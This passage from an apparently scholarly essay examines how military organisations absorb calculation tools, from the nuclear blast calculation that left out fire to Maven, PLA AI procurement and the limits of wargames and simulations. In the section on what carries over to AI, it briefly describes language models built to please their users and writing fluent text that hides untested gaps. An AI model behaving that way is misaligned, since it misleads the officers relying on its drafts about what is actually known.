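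In October 2004, the war plan still did not count fire as a way of destroying targets. Whether it does now is not public, but St. Ledger's introduction suggests that little had changed by 2017. The introduction describes no target type for fire and mentions thermal radiation only for targets that consist of people. A user of the official damage calculator enters the target's code, the weapon's yield, accuracy and height of burst, and a few distances, but nothing about how much there is to burn nearby. The program's maintainers also keep its inputs the same between versions so that older planning software keeps working. This is sensible engineering, but it makes a new kind of damage easiest to add if someone can express it in the old terms, as Brode did.

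The omission has also affected advice to political leaders. During the India-Pakistan crisis in May 2002, the United States wanted to warn both governments what a nuclear war would do. Eden reports that the intelligence estimate prepared for this warning put the dead at 12 million, without counting deaths from mass fire.

### What reviewers disputed

The most hostile review was Peter Zimmerman's *Whole World on Fire* (2005). He thought Eden was alleging a conspiracy, and saw only ordinary government inertia himself. Brode and Lewis, who had worked inside the system, agreed there was no conspiracy. Eden replied in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that she had argued against any explanation of the omission based on organisational interests. Zimmerman then conceded that perhaps he should not have described the book that way.

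He had a better argument about timing. He wrote that nobody could reliably calculate a mass fire in the early Cold War and that usable algorithms only appeared in the 1980s, so a planner in 1955 had no method to apply. Eden answers that the method did not exist because so little work had gone into it, and she quotes Brode as saying that fire could have entered the calculations in 1948, 1954 or 1958. Brode's claim is plausible, given how quickly a small team made progress later, but it is a judgement about what might have happened, and he admits that he is not a disinterested bystander.

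They also disagreed about the height of the explosion. Eden's book opens with a 300-kiloton weapon bursting 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. For comparable blast effects, the height of burst has to rise with the cube root of the yield. The Hiroshima bomb exploded at about 1,800 feet, so Eden's weapon, which is 20 times as powerful, should explode at about 5,000 feet. Zimmerman argued that a lower burst shrinks the area of blast damage and makes fire look relatively worse. Brode replied that 1,500 feet was not unreasonable for a planner who wanted to destroy the Pentagon's underground levels. The ratio of fire damage to blast damage, which Eden gives as "two to five times", therefore varies partly with what the planner is trying to destroy. The two sides are closer on very large weapons than their tone suggests, since Zimmerman also regards these as mainly incendiary.

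The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson raised a more basic objection, that Eden should not have taken sides on the science. Eden agrees in her response that the science was contested. She had meant to describe impartially how two groups of experts saw fire, but Brode and Postol convinced her, and she decided to treat the question as settled. If Brode and Postol were wrong, the planners' decision to leave fire out was a reasonable technical judgement, and we can learn much less about organisations from the case.

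Gusterson also wanted more about presidents and their policies, a complaint similar to Krasner's about Allison. Eden answers that presidential directives left the military much freedom over the details, and that she saw no sign of high-level politics in the decision not to include fire damage. Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, suggests that planners found firestorms too horrible to think about, or feared that the public would. Eden had looked for both motives and found neither, although she allows that a study of senior Air Force officers might find them. Cunningham, who admired the book, thought readers might wonder whether it relied too heavily on a few participants' accounts.

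These objections don't change the fact that the planners had a detailed routine for calculating blast damage and none for fire. Even Zimmerman accepts some truth in the claim that blast determined which weapons the government bought.

### How a formula generates requirements

A nuclear war plan includes a damage expectancy, the chance that a weapon assigned to a target will damage it to a stated level. St. Ledger gives the usual formula, which multiplies the chances that the weapon survives until launch, gets through the defences, works properly and, having exploded, destroys the target.

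In an invented example, a weapon has a 0.90 chance of surviving before launch, 0.85 of working, 0.95 of penetrating and 0.90 of destroying the target. The product is about 0.65. If a planner assigns several weapons and their results are independent, the target survives only if all of them fail. Two weapons therefore give a 1 − (0.35 × 0.35), or about 0.88, chance of destroying it, and three give about 0.96. A planner who has to meet a 90 per cent standard must assign three weapons, although two would miss it by only about two percentage points, and nobody has to judge whether this particular target deserves the third.

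Leaving out fire affects only the last of the four chances, the chance that an explosion destroys the target, so the table varies that one and keeps the other three the same.

| Chance that an explosion destroys the target | One weapon | Two weapons | Three weapons | Weapons needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 2 |
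| 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 2 |

If counting fire raises the chance that an arriving weapon destroys its target from 0.90 to 0.95, two weapons just meet the standard. That is one fewer per target, or a hundred fewer across a hundred such targets. For a factory that blast alone would destroy half the time, the requirement could fall from six to two. One weapon would not be enough even if fire made destruction certain on arrival, because the weapon could still be lost on the way. Fire would presumably make no difference for a buried missile silo.

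Planners may not be able to treat the weapons as independent. St. Ledger explains that if several arrive at about the same time, the planner assumes the first explosion destroys the rest. Extra weapons then guard only against failures before the explosion, so the overall chance of destroying the target can never exceed the chance that one explosion destroys it. In the invented example that limit is 0.90, so no number of weapons quite reaches the standard. If fire raised the limit to 0.95, three weapons would be enough.

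President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, wrote at the time that judging damage by blast alone might lead to overkill and to "unjustified additional 'force requirements'". Eden considers this an important part of why the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads. The arithmetic supports her view that it increased the number of warheads, but cannot show by how much. That would depend on the real values for thousands of targets and on how much the calculation determined the number of weapons.

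Leaving out fire can also be defended on principle. St. Ledger describes an estimate as "offensive conservative" when the attacker deliberately assumes the worst about its own weapons, so that the real damage will be at least as great as the plan predicts. A planner who must be sure of destroying a command post can reasonably ignore a fire that might not take hold. But an official who wants to know how many people will die would get an estimate that is too low. The 2002 estimate for India and Pakistan carried the omission over from planning attacks to predicting deaths.

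### What carries over to AI

Eden's case is most relevant to software with fixed inputs. Maven can rank the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and in the river example the staff's software scored plans on speed and losses. Such systems give no weight to a factor that has no input field, however important it is, just as the blast calculation gave none to fire. Canter recommends that agencies leave automated prioritisation to older kinds of AI that follow explicit rules written by people, because somebody can trace how they reached a result. This would help with accountability, but the blast calculation was traceable too. Anyone with access could see that it left out fire, and the war plan still left it out for decades.

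A language model has no such list of fields, and it can write about danger to the bridge or the enemy commander's nerve as easily as about march times. If an officer asked a current model what an estimate based on blast alone leaves out, it would very probably mention fire, because Eden and her critics have published a lot about it. Brode, by contrast, needed more than ten years and government funding to get fire considered. The claim that organisations plan for what they can calculate, at least in its simplest form, is therefore weaker for language models than it was for nuclear targeting.

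AI may instead limit planning to what is in the data and what reads well. Suppose nobody has tested the soft ground on the river's southern bank. An engineer filling in a form would have to leave that box empty, and someone might notice. A language model can write a smooth sentence about "trafficability" from general knowledge of river banks, which makes the draft look complete. An officer in a hurry is also more likely to keep a paragraph that sounds like a staff paper than an awkward one that admits a gap. Canter worries about "trendslop", by which he means text full of empty national security jargon, and about models designed to please their users. He wants to use AI as a devil's advocate against the plan, which could expose some of these gaps.

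The analogy has other weaknesses. Bakich, in a short review of *Whole World on Fire*, points out that organisations find it hardest to change their planning when the consequences of not changing are small or not immediately visible. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no battle could show the planners that they were wrong. A division that misjudges a river bank will find out the same day. Most peacetime plans are never tested against an enemy, however, and even in war feedback may not be enough. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian army officer, recalls how American forces in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors. He cites a study in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure of success, yet it remained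 in use, as did computerised scores for the security of hamlets. Unlike Eden's planners, who mostly believed in their method, these commanders reported the numbers despite knowing that the method was poor.

The vulnerability system has also been in use since the early 1950s, which gave it time to shape careers and research budgets. Language models change every few months, and a weakness in one model may be fixed in the next release. A shared template or set of required inputs could last much longer, as the damage calculator's inputs have. For Eden's story to repeat itself with AI, headquarters would have to stop training and promoting people who understand what the software handles badly.

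Correcting an omission should take much less work in a headquarters that drafts its plans with a language model. Brode got as far as he did by putting fire into the form that planners already used, which took years of modelling. The equivalent now might be one extra line in the shared prompt, telling the model to list what nobody has measured, though someone would still have to realise that the line was needed.

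## Theories of military change and what each predicts for AI

American nuclear planners kept their blast calculation for decades after critics pointed out what it missed. But armed forces also adopt new routines, sometimes very quickly. The argument that they may reshape planning around AI rests on the assumption that they often do so without proof that the new routine works better. Scholars have debated since the 1980s what makes armed forces change. Grissom (2006), in *The future of military innovation studies*, sorted the explanations into four schools: civilian intervention, rivalry between services, competition within a service, and culture. Two other theories also bear on AI. One, from sociology, explains why organisations copy each other. The other, by Michael Horowitz, explains which forces have the money and flexibility to adopt something new.

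### Civilians, rivals and careers

Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces left to themselves rarely change much. Officers have spent their careers mastering existing methods, and new ones threaten their standing. Change comes when a foreign threat frightens civilian leaders enough to intervene. Civilians seldom know enough to design a new way of fighting, so they need a "maverick", a dissenting officer who already has one in mind.

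His best case is British air defence before the Second World War. The Royal Air Force preferred bombers and doubted that any defence could reliably stop enemy bombers. As Germany rearmed, ministers pressed for fighters, and in December 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, shifted the aircraft programme towards fighters. Meanwhile Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, was joining radar stations, observers and squadrons into the system that won the Battle of Britain. Stephen Rosen later disputed how much credit the ministers deserve, because RAF officers had worked on air defence since the First World War.

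Rivalry between services can produce change even without a new threat. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower's defence policy favoured nuclear weapons, and therefore the Air Force, and cut the Army's budget and troop numbers. *The Pentomic Era* (Bacevich, 1986) describes how the Army responded by rebuilding each division around five battle groups. These could spread out to survive atomic attack and had atomic weapons of their own, which gave the Army a claim to a role in nuclear war. Commanders found the new divisions hard to control and weak in conventional fighting, and the Army began replacing them about five years later. This is a fairly close precedent for reshaping around AI, since an army reorganised itself around a weapon partly for the sake of its budget, and it also shows that an army can reverse such a change.

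Rosen's own theory, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), is that peacetime innovation starts when respected senior officers develop a new theory of victory, meaning an account of what the next war will be like and how to win it. They then have to create a path to promotion for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting. Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain, did this for American naval aviation between 1921 and 1933. He kept the Navy's fliers inside the Navy, and a 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for officers qualified in aviation, so an officer could fly and still hope to become an admiral. On this theory, deep change takes about as long as young officers need to reach high command.

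### Culture, imitation and capacity

Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) begins with a decision by French politicians, who were wary of a professional army and cut conscription to one year in 1928. French officers assumed that conscripts with so little training could only defend, or attack slowly under close control, so they wrote a defensive doctrine. Kier argued that the officers drew this conclusion from what they already believed about conscripts, and that one-year service did not require it.

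According to Griffin's *Military Innovation Studies* (2017), Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff identified three ways militaries can change despite such beliefs. Senior leaders can reshape the culture, an outside shock can compel change, or a military can imitate other professional militaries. Farrell studied a case of imitation in the Irish Army after 1922. Its founders had just fought a guerrilla war against Britain, which was still the most likely invader. They nevertheless built a small conventional army on the British model, because that was what a national army was supposed to look like.

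Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave a general account of such copying in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), which describes three pressures that make organisations more alike, whether or not they become more efficient. Governments and other powerful bodies impose rules, uncertain organisations copy those that seem successful, and professionals who trained in the same schools bring the same ideas to every employer. One of their examples is late nineteenth-century Japan, which looked to France as a model for its army and to Britain for its navy. Japan later switched to the Prussian model for its army, after Prussia had beaten France. The switch may have been a search for legitimacy or a sensible lesson from the war, and the two motives are often hard to tell apart.

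Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adopting a military innovation takes money and organisational capital. An organisation has more of this capital if it experiments, is fairly young and defines its main task broadly. Suicide bombing costs little, so money doesn't explain why some groups adopted it and others didn't. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long-established methods, never took it up, while many newer groups did. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and reorganisation, and few navies have operated them well.

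### Change from below

Grissom's main complaint was that all four schools explain change from the top down, and that researchers knew little about innovation by units in the field. *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, a Small Wars Journal paper, classes Rosen's theory as bottom-up, presumably because the change starts inside the service, but that change still depends on admirals.

The many studies that followed Grissom's article, which Griffin reviews, found plenty of innovation by units in Iraq and Afghanistan, but also reasons to doubt that it lasts. Nina Kollars studied gun trucks, cargo trucks to which soldiers in Vietnam and again in Iraq added armour and machine guns. The soldiers solved the immediate problem well, but their work did not necessarily lead to permanent change in the army. Sergio Catignani, who studied the British army in Afghanistan, argued that good improvisation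 at low levels can even reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. Similarly, a captain in a headquarters might work out a very good way to check an AI model's draft plans without her successor ever hearing of it.

Each of these theories implies something about AI in planning that could turn out to be false.

| Theory | What it predicts for planning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
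| Posen: civilian intervention | Planning changes where civilians keep pressing and an officer has a method ready | Deep change in headquarters that no civilian has pressed |
| Rivalry between services | Each service promotes its own planning system in budget disputes | The services settle on one shared system |
| Rosen: careers | Standards change only once officers who plan with AI rise to command | Standards change across the force within a few years, while promotions follow the old pattern |
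| Kier and Farrell: culture | Forces with the same software use it differently, in line with what they already believe | Different countries' plans become alike after they adopt the same tool |
| DiMaggio and Powell: imitation | Forces adopt what admired forces have before testing it, and titles change more than work | Forces wait for their own tests and drop tools that fail |
| Horowitz: capacity | Cheap models spread everywhere, but headquarters used to experimenting change most | Old, specialised headquarters change just as much |
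| Change from below | Units on operations change first, and doctrine follows late or never | New manuals come first and units follow them |

### Lindsay's case against military AI

These theories mostly assume that the new method can work. Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech doubts that AI can work in much of war, more because of the nature of war than because of the software. His argument rests on a way of dividing up decisions that he developed with the economist Avi Goldfarb.

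Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting the weather. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome is worth. A person may know from a forecast that it will probably rain, but whether she should carry an umbrella depends on how much she minds getting wet. They conclude that AI, by making prediction easier, makes good data and human judgement more valuable, because organisations that use more prediction need more of both. They repeated this conclusion in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

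They sort military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgement is:

- With plentiful data and clear goals, as in much of logistics and administration, they expect automation.
- With sparse data and difficult judgement, as in strategy and command, people keep the advantage.
- With sparse data and clear goals, automation is risky, because the machine pursues its goal on bad information. Their example is a targeting error.
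- With plentiful data and difficult judgement, people and machines have to work together. They put intelligence and planning here.

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that businesses get good data and agreed goals from stable institutions, such as shared technical standards, enforceable agreements and settled expectations about what other people will do. A ride-sharing company can automate routing and billing because it has standard maps and records of many earlier trips. In war, the enemy hides, lies and changes its methods. Commanders may not know which variables matter, let alone their values, and governments, allies and services disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

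Lindsay tests this against Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell's eight conditions for a task to suit machine learning. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, a large set of examples, and clear goals with clear feedback. It should not require physical dexterity, a detailed explanation of the answer, or long chains of reasoning that draw on common sense. It should tolerate some error and not change quickly. Lindsay thinks tolerance for error is the only condition that war meets at all easily, and that hostage rescues and nuclear operations don't meet even that one. The division's river crossing would fail most of the conditions. No archive holds records of thousands of crossings of this river against this enemy, and the enemy battalion may move because it has seen the bridging equipment arrive.

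His historical parallel is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s American project to build a shield against Soviet missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels, arguing that nobody could write reliable software for it. The designers could not know the enemy's weapons and decoys in advance, and they could never test the system under real conditions. Ordinary military software becomes reliable because people repair it in use, and programmers had flown out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix it. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. A planning staff usually has days, so the parallel is weaker for planning than for missile defence.

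Lindsay still expects armed forces to use AI, and thinks it will do best in the parts of war that most resemble peace, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis, where procedures already produce orderly data. He also expects enemies to corrupt that data and to move the fighting to places where the systems perform badly. More reliance on AI would then make forces more complicated and more dependent on the people who repair the systems, negotiate access to data and decide what to ask.

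Lindsay is sceptical about what AI can do in battle, but he expects organisations to rearrange themselves to use it, which supports the case for reshaping. He writes that large-scale military AI will work only if armed forces make their own activities more institutionalised or fight in more institutionalised settings. A staff might, for example, change its routine by standardising its running estimates so that a model can read them.

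### Whether the models of 2026 change the argument

Some details of the argument are out of date. Current models can work through long problems and draw on very broad knowledge, so the condition about reasoning and common sense no longer excludes much staff work. They don't need thousands of labelled river crossings, because they have learned from general text and can read the corps order. They can explain an answer at any length, although the explanation may not match how they reached it.

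The line between prediction and judgement has also become less clear. A current model can advise someone whether to take an umbrella after asking how far she has to walk. It can also read a commander's written guidance and rank three river-crossing plans by how well they fit it. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the model is then predicting the commander's judgement, and it may do this well. Someone still has to decide how many lives to risk for the bridgehead and be accountable for that decision.

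The part about institutions has held up better. Planners cannot use a stronger model to find out whether an untested river bank will bear a tank, or to settle an argument between allies about the aim of a campaign. Secrecy is another obstacle. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that secure computing power was one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because it cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). This also matters for Horowitz's theory, because a chatbot costs little per user but a good model on a secret network is expensive.

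Goldfarb and Lindsay give good reasons to think that using AI well takes more human judgement, but an organisation can need more judgement and still fail to supply it, even with better models. If armed forces adopt AI to satisfy a minister or keep up with a rival, they may start using its predictions but neglect the people who should question them.

### The XVIII Airborne Corps

The best-documented case is the XVIII Airborne Corps, the Army headquarters that helped turn Maven into a working targeting system. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and a visit to one of the corps' development exercises.

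The story starts much as Posen would expect. In 2017 Bob Work, the civilian deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to bring AI into operations. He chose Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer who had already written about connecting intelligence with operations, to lead it. Cukor fits Posen's description of a maverick. The Army first gave the work to a military intelligence brigade, but Cukor found a better partner in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer at the corps.

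Much of the later development came from lower levels of the military. The corps' Scarlet Dragon series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of its headquarters, according to the Department of War. Developers worked in 90-day cycles, and soldiers tried the results in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged it by how efficiently the corps handled targets rather than by software milestones.

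Probasco claims that about 20 people in the corps matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000, which she says is widely considered the most efficient in American military history. Kahn and colleagues describe a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting, whereas Probasco describes a hundredfold cut in people. She compares a cell in exercises with one in a real war, and does not explain how anyone measured performance.

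The figure of 20 also leaves out many of the people who made the system work. At least 21 companies took part, and perhaps as many as 70. Some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers in exercises and deployed with them. Counting these people makes the case more consistent with Lindsay's claim that AI makes armed forces more dependent on people, although many of the people they depend on now work for contractors.

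It is less clear that the corps reshaped its work in the strict sense. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at the conference Harper covered that operators take the process and "reconstruct it" once they have the algorithms. That meets the first condition for reshaping, a changed routine, and perhaps the second, that the change suits what the machine can produce. The third is that the change persists even when the staff knows the output is poor, and Probasco's evidence suggests otherwise. The software's workflow fitted the corps' standard processes, and operators still judged the algorithms by their own standard, switching them off when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. Targeting made this easier because, unlike most planning, it gives quick feedback, since a round either hits the practice target or misses it.

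Rivalry between services explains less of this case than one might expect. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force all joined the exercises. The Marines opened the system to all their commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Coast Guard included it in an updated force plan a month later (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Probasco found more friction between the intelligence and operations communities, partly over money. This friction is closer to the competition within a service that Rosen describes.

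The career path that Rosen's theory requires is harder to find. Probasco recommends that promotions reward officers who understand operations, technology and contracting, which suggests that the corps succeeded before the Army had a reliable way of producing such officers. A separate branch of AI specialists would meet Rosen's condition only if its members could go on to command divisions. The corps may also be unusual within the Army, since its chief technology officer, Robert Braun, said in 2025 that the Army still had to establish an innovative culture throughout the force (AFCEA).

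The number of Maven users roughly doubled between January and September 2026. Mazol linked the increase to the Iran war and said that people want the system once they "see the power of it". Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the other tasks Maven now supports include logistics, readiness and budgeting. The increase could reflect sensible learning from a success or imitation, depending on whether a system that worked for strikes also works for these tasks.

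Lindsay expected AI to give the best results in logistics and administration, but Stanley says that the department is already "really good" at tactical uses and struggles to connect its supply data. Lindsay could reply that targeting was already one of the more standardised activities in war, with fixed steps and plentiful images. That is plausible, but the theory is hard to test if any success can count afterwards as proof that the task was institutionalised.

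### The Pentagon's own offices

Samuel Canter's account of Pentagon staff work suggests that AI has changed much less there. In September 2026, nine months after the department opened its AI portal, GenAI.mil, Canter wrote that the typical action officer, who does the daily work of the bureaucracy, has essentially the same duties as in 1996 or 1956. These officers make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate with other offices. By then the department counted well over a million users of the portal, which is consistent with Canter's account if officers use it to write papers they would have written anyway.

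An order from the top can come to nothing. Canter inherited an overdue one for a new decision-support tool, which the department's deputy had signed days before leaving office. It depended on technical infrastructure that did not exist, and its reporting requirements gave senior executives a reason to oppose it. No standing body was responsible for follow-up, and the project failed quietly. Canter adds that too much automation would probably have made the bad idea look more legitimate. By contrast, Work's 2017 initiative had a budget, a determined colonel and a corps that wanted the result. Both outcomes fit Posen's theory, because civilian intervention needs someone inside the organisation to carry it through.

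This is one official's experience, in an essay that argues for more automation, and he writes about Washington offices rather than divisions in the field. The content of the work can also change while the duties stay the same. For example, a staff can keep producing its comparison table but drop danger to the bridge from it. Canter's evidence therefore supports absorption at the level of tasks and products, but it can't show whether officers' criteria have shifted.

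Some changes may be mainly symbolic. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and web domain, according to a notice carried by Newsroom America. DiMaggio and Powell's theory would predict renamings like this, but a new name doesn't prove that the office's work has stayed the same.

### China

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is a useful comparison because it has a different command culture and watches the Americans closely. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some sought software to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media. At least one sought to help operational commanders plan responses to major events. Most of the requests had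 small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The requests show what the PLA wanted to buy, which may differ a good deal from what its staffs use.

The PLA sees decision-support systems partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers, while American officials talk more about speed and scale. Kier would expect this sort of difference between two forces buying similar software. The difference could also reshape planning more deeply in China, because a force that doubts its officers' judgement has less reason to let them overrule the machine. Goldfarb and Lindsay would see a problem, since the PLA may be short of the judgement that AI requires. In 2020 they asked whether it had the skills and flexibility to use AI well.

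There are signs of imitation too. Liu (2026) reports that in April 2026 the PLA's newspaper called the war with Iran a "turning point" and urged faster integration of AI. The newspaper said AI had for the first time been part of the whole cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis to planning and assessment. There is much less public evidence of AI's use in planning than this claim suggests, and the best-supported use of Claude in the war was summarising reports. Chinese staffs could therefore copy a way of planning that American staffs have not adopted.

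The PLA's early use of the Chinese language model DeepSeek looks more like what Lindsay predicted. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, mentions a manual from a mobilisation office in Nanjing on using the model for evacuation planning and other non-combat tasks. CW Pakistan describes a more ambitious project in a Chinese paper from March 2026, in which researchers had built a language-model tool into a command platform for battalion-level operations.

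According to The Decoder, researchers at Xi'an Technological University say their DeepSeek-based system can analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a planning team. That would make it 3,600 times as fast, but the claim, like Scale AI's figure of 36 per cent, is only about speed, not the quality of the analysis.

The PLA is doing more than following fashion, however. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related journals and newspapers and found that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise serious obstacles to integrating AI.

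### Deep change or absorption

The evidence supports the premise about adoption more strongly for planning than for targeting. In targeting, the corps had exercise results before Maven spread across the services, and its soldiers rejected algorithms that failed. No comparable public results exist for AI in campaign planning. Armed forces are extending the software to planning anyway, partly because it worked for targeting and partly because civilian leaders want it.

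Posen and Rosen both give reasons to expect AI to reshape planning deeply. Posen's theory implies that this could happen within a few years and stall when the civilians behind it leave. Rosen's implies that it would have to wait until officers who learned to plan with AI are in command, and that it would then be hard to undo because those officers would help choose their successors. Rivalry could also produce deep change, though it might not last, judging by the Army's atomic divisions. Lindsay's argument implies narrower changes in how staffs record and standardise information.

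Work on culture and imitation gives more reason to expect that military organisations will absorb AI into existing planning practices. Staffs would use AI to do what they already value, and headquarters would acquire the offices and software expected of them but keep their old briefings. Horowitz's theory implies that a few experimental headquarters would change a great deal and most would change little. Research on change from below suggests that even those few may not pass on what they learn.

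Division exercises could distinguish absorption from reshaping better than the number of users, which would rise in either case. Army trainers already watch which planning steps a staff skips, so they could also collect running estimates and comparison tables from before and after a headquarters adopts AI, then take the software away for a day. The result would point to absorption if the staff returned to its earlier criteria, and to reshaping if its comparison table still left out danger to the bridge. Repeating the exercise each year and checking the results against promotion lists would also help to separate Posen's theory from Rosen's, because it would show whether the criteria changed before the people in command did.

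## Wargames and simulations as evidence for a plan

A plan that has held up in a wargame is easier to defend to a general than one based on a major's hunch. The Pentagon gave games and computer models such authority long before AI agents could play in them. Contributors to War on the Rocks complain that analysis has been "a mantra of truth" there since Robert McNamara brought in systems analysis in the 1960s. The third premise of the argument for reshaping planning is that machine outputs carry authority, and the record of wargames and simulations is a good test of it. The authority a result deserves depends on the kind of exercise that produced it.

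### What each method can support

Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, define a simulation as a model that represents the main parts of a system and how they interact over time. A wargame may use a simulation, but people make some or all of the main decisions. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, uses the naval analyst Peter Perla's definition, in which no real forces take part and the players' decisions both shape events and respond to them. CIMSEC's *Revamping Wargaming Education for the U.S. Department of Defense* notes that US joint doctrine also specifies that people make the decisions. By that standard, a game between two AI agents is a simulation, even if its sponsor calls it a wargame.

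In the river-crossing example, the staff's game showed that the guns covering the bridge would have to move just as the enemy's guns came within range. Playing the plan once is enough to find such a problem, but not to show how likely it is, because another officer playing the enemy might have kept his guns back. A simulation can repeat the crossing thousands of times and show how often the problem occurs, but only under the conditions its programmers described. An analysis compares the candidate plans, with or without games and simulations, and examines which assumptions the recommendation depends on.

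Researchers disagree about what makes a game's result valid. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?* (2024) treats a wargame as a thought experiment and judges it by how faithfully the players' decisions reflect their understanding of the situation. Winning is a poor test of this, since dice may settle the outcome and two players can make the same move for different reasons. *Why Wargaming Works*, by Perla and McGrady, puts more weight on how a game affects its players, who may become better at making real decisions. If an AI agent plays the enemy, the officer who would otherwise have played that role gets no practice.

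Rubel warns that wargames can produce "valid-looking garbage". He doesn't think most games are fatally flawed, but he complains that the field has no accepted criteria for telling which ones are, so opinions of a prominent game too often depend on organisational politics.

### Ten thousand runs of the same assumption

Simulations have a different weakness in that their results can merely reflect the programmers' assumptions. Suppose the enemy will fire two missiles at the bridge, and the plan succeeds if the division's air defence shoots both of them down. If the programmers assume that each defending missile has a 0.79 chance of hitting, the plan will succeed in about 62 per cent of 10,000 runs, because 0.79 × 0.79 is about 0.62.

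If a plan succeeds in 62 per cent of 10,000 simulation runs, the standard error of that rate is the square root of 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.005. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so the staff can truthfully tell the commander that the plan succeeded in 62 per cent of runs, plus or minus 1 percentage point.

Lowering the assumed hit rate from 0.79 to 0.67 reduces the success rate from 62 to 45 per cent, a drop 17 times the stated margin. More runs at the original setting would not have revealed this. A million runs would narrow the margin to a tenth of a point but leave it centred on 62. The interval measures how far a limited number of runs may stray from the model's own long-run average, not whether 0.79 is right.

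| Assumed chance that a defending missile hits | Success in 10,000 runs | 95% interval from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 36% | ±0.9 points |
| 0.67 | 45% | ±1.0 |
| 0.73 | 53% | ±1.0 |
| 0.79 | 62% | ±1.0 |
| 0.85 | 72% | ±0.9 |
| 0.90 | 81% | ±0.8 |

The assumed hit rate might come from test firings. If the manufacturer fired 24 missiles and 19 hit, the rate is 0.79, but a 95 per cent interval on so few firings runs from about 0.60 to 0.91. The crossing's chance of success could therefore be between about a third and about four-fifths, assuming the enemy's missiles behave like the targets on the test range. A commander who sees only "62 per cent, plus or minus 1" would not know how uncertain the estimate is.

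### Models on a base of sand

Combat models contain many assumed values of this kind, and around 1990 some of the people who built the models told the Pentagon how little evidence supported them. Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal wrote a paper on the problem after a workshop of experienced modellers in December 1989. Davis worked at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, and Blumenthal advised the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. They said that nobody at the workshop opposed models, but complained that the Pentagon was enthusiastic about faster computers and networked games and spent little on finding out how combat works.

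Davis and Blumenthal wrote that military organisations often required a new model to give the same answers as the old one, only faster. It might also have to make the organisation's favoured weapon or force look good, or agree with the impressions of the most senior officer concerned. A model that passes such tests is unlikely to change anyone's plan. Its authority comes partly from agreeing with what its owners already believe, which looks more like an organisation absorbing a model into its existing planning than reshaping its planning around the model.

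Many large games underestimated how much an attacker gains from surprise, speed and outflanking, so officers who played them learned that an offensive fails without a big advantage in numbers. In November 1990, when the United States was considering a ground attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts' combat models dealt almost entirely with American and allied forces on the defensive.

Studies contradicted one another and their sponsors seldom asked why, although any analyst could in principle have challenged these results. In 1989, when NATO wanted to know the smallest force that could hold its front if both sides reduced their arms, estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions. The analysts who presented them did not at first mention the uncertainty or the disagreement. One observer, whom Davis and Blumenthal quote anonymously, blamed competition for money and for senior officers' attention,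 and wrote that submitting one's work to professional criticism was suicidal in that climate.

They proposed an Office of Military Science, which would pay for historical research, compare models and publish the disagreements. The Pentagon had started some modelling reforms, but they thought these did not go far enough. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) makes the same complaint and traces it back to a 1975 study for RAND. Three analysts published a partial rebuttal in a military operations research journal in December 2018. The Dupuy Institute replied that modellers had long known about the problem but had been slow to deal with it. The institute specialises in data from past battles, so it has a stake in the argument, but neither side seems to think the evidence behind the models is good.

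### Millennium Challenge 2002

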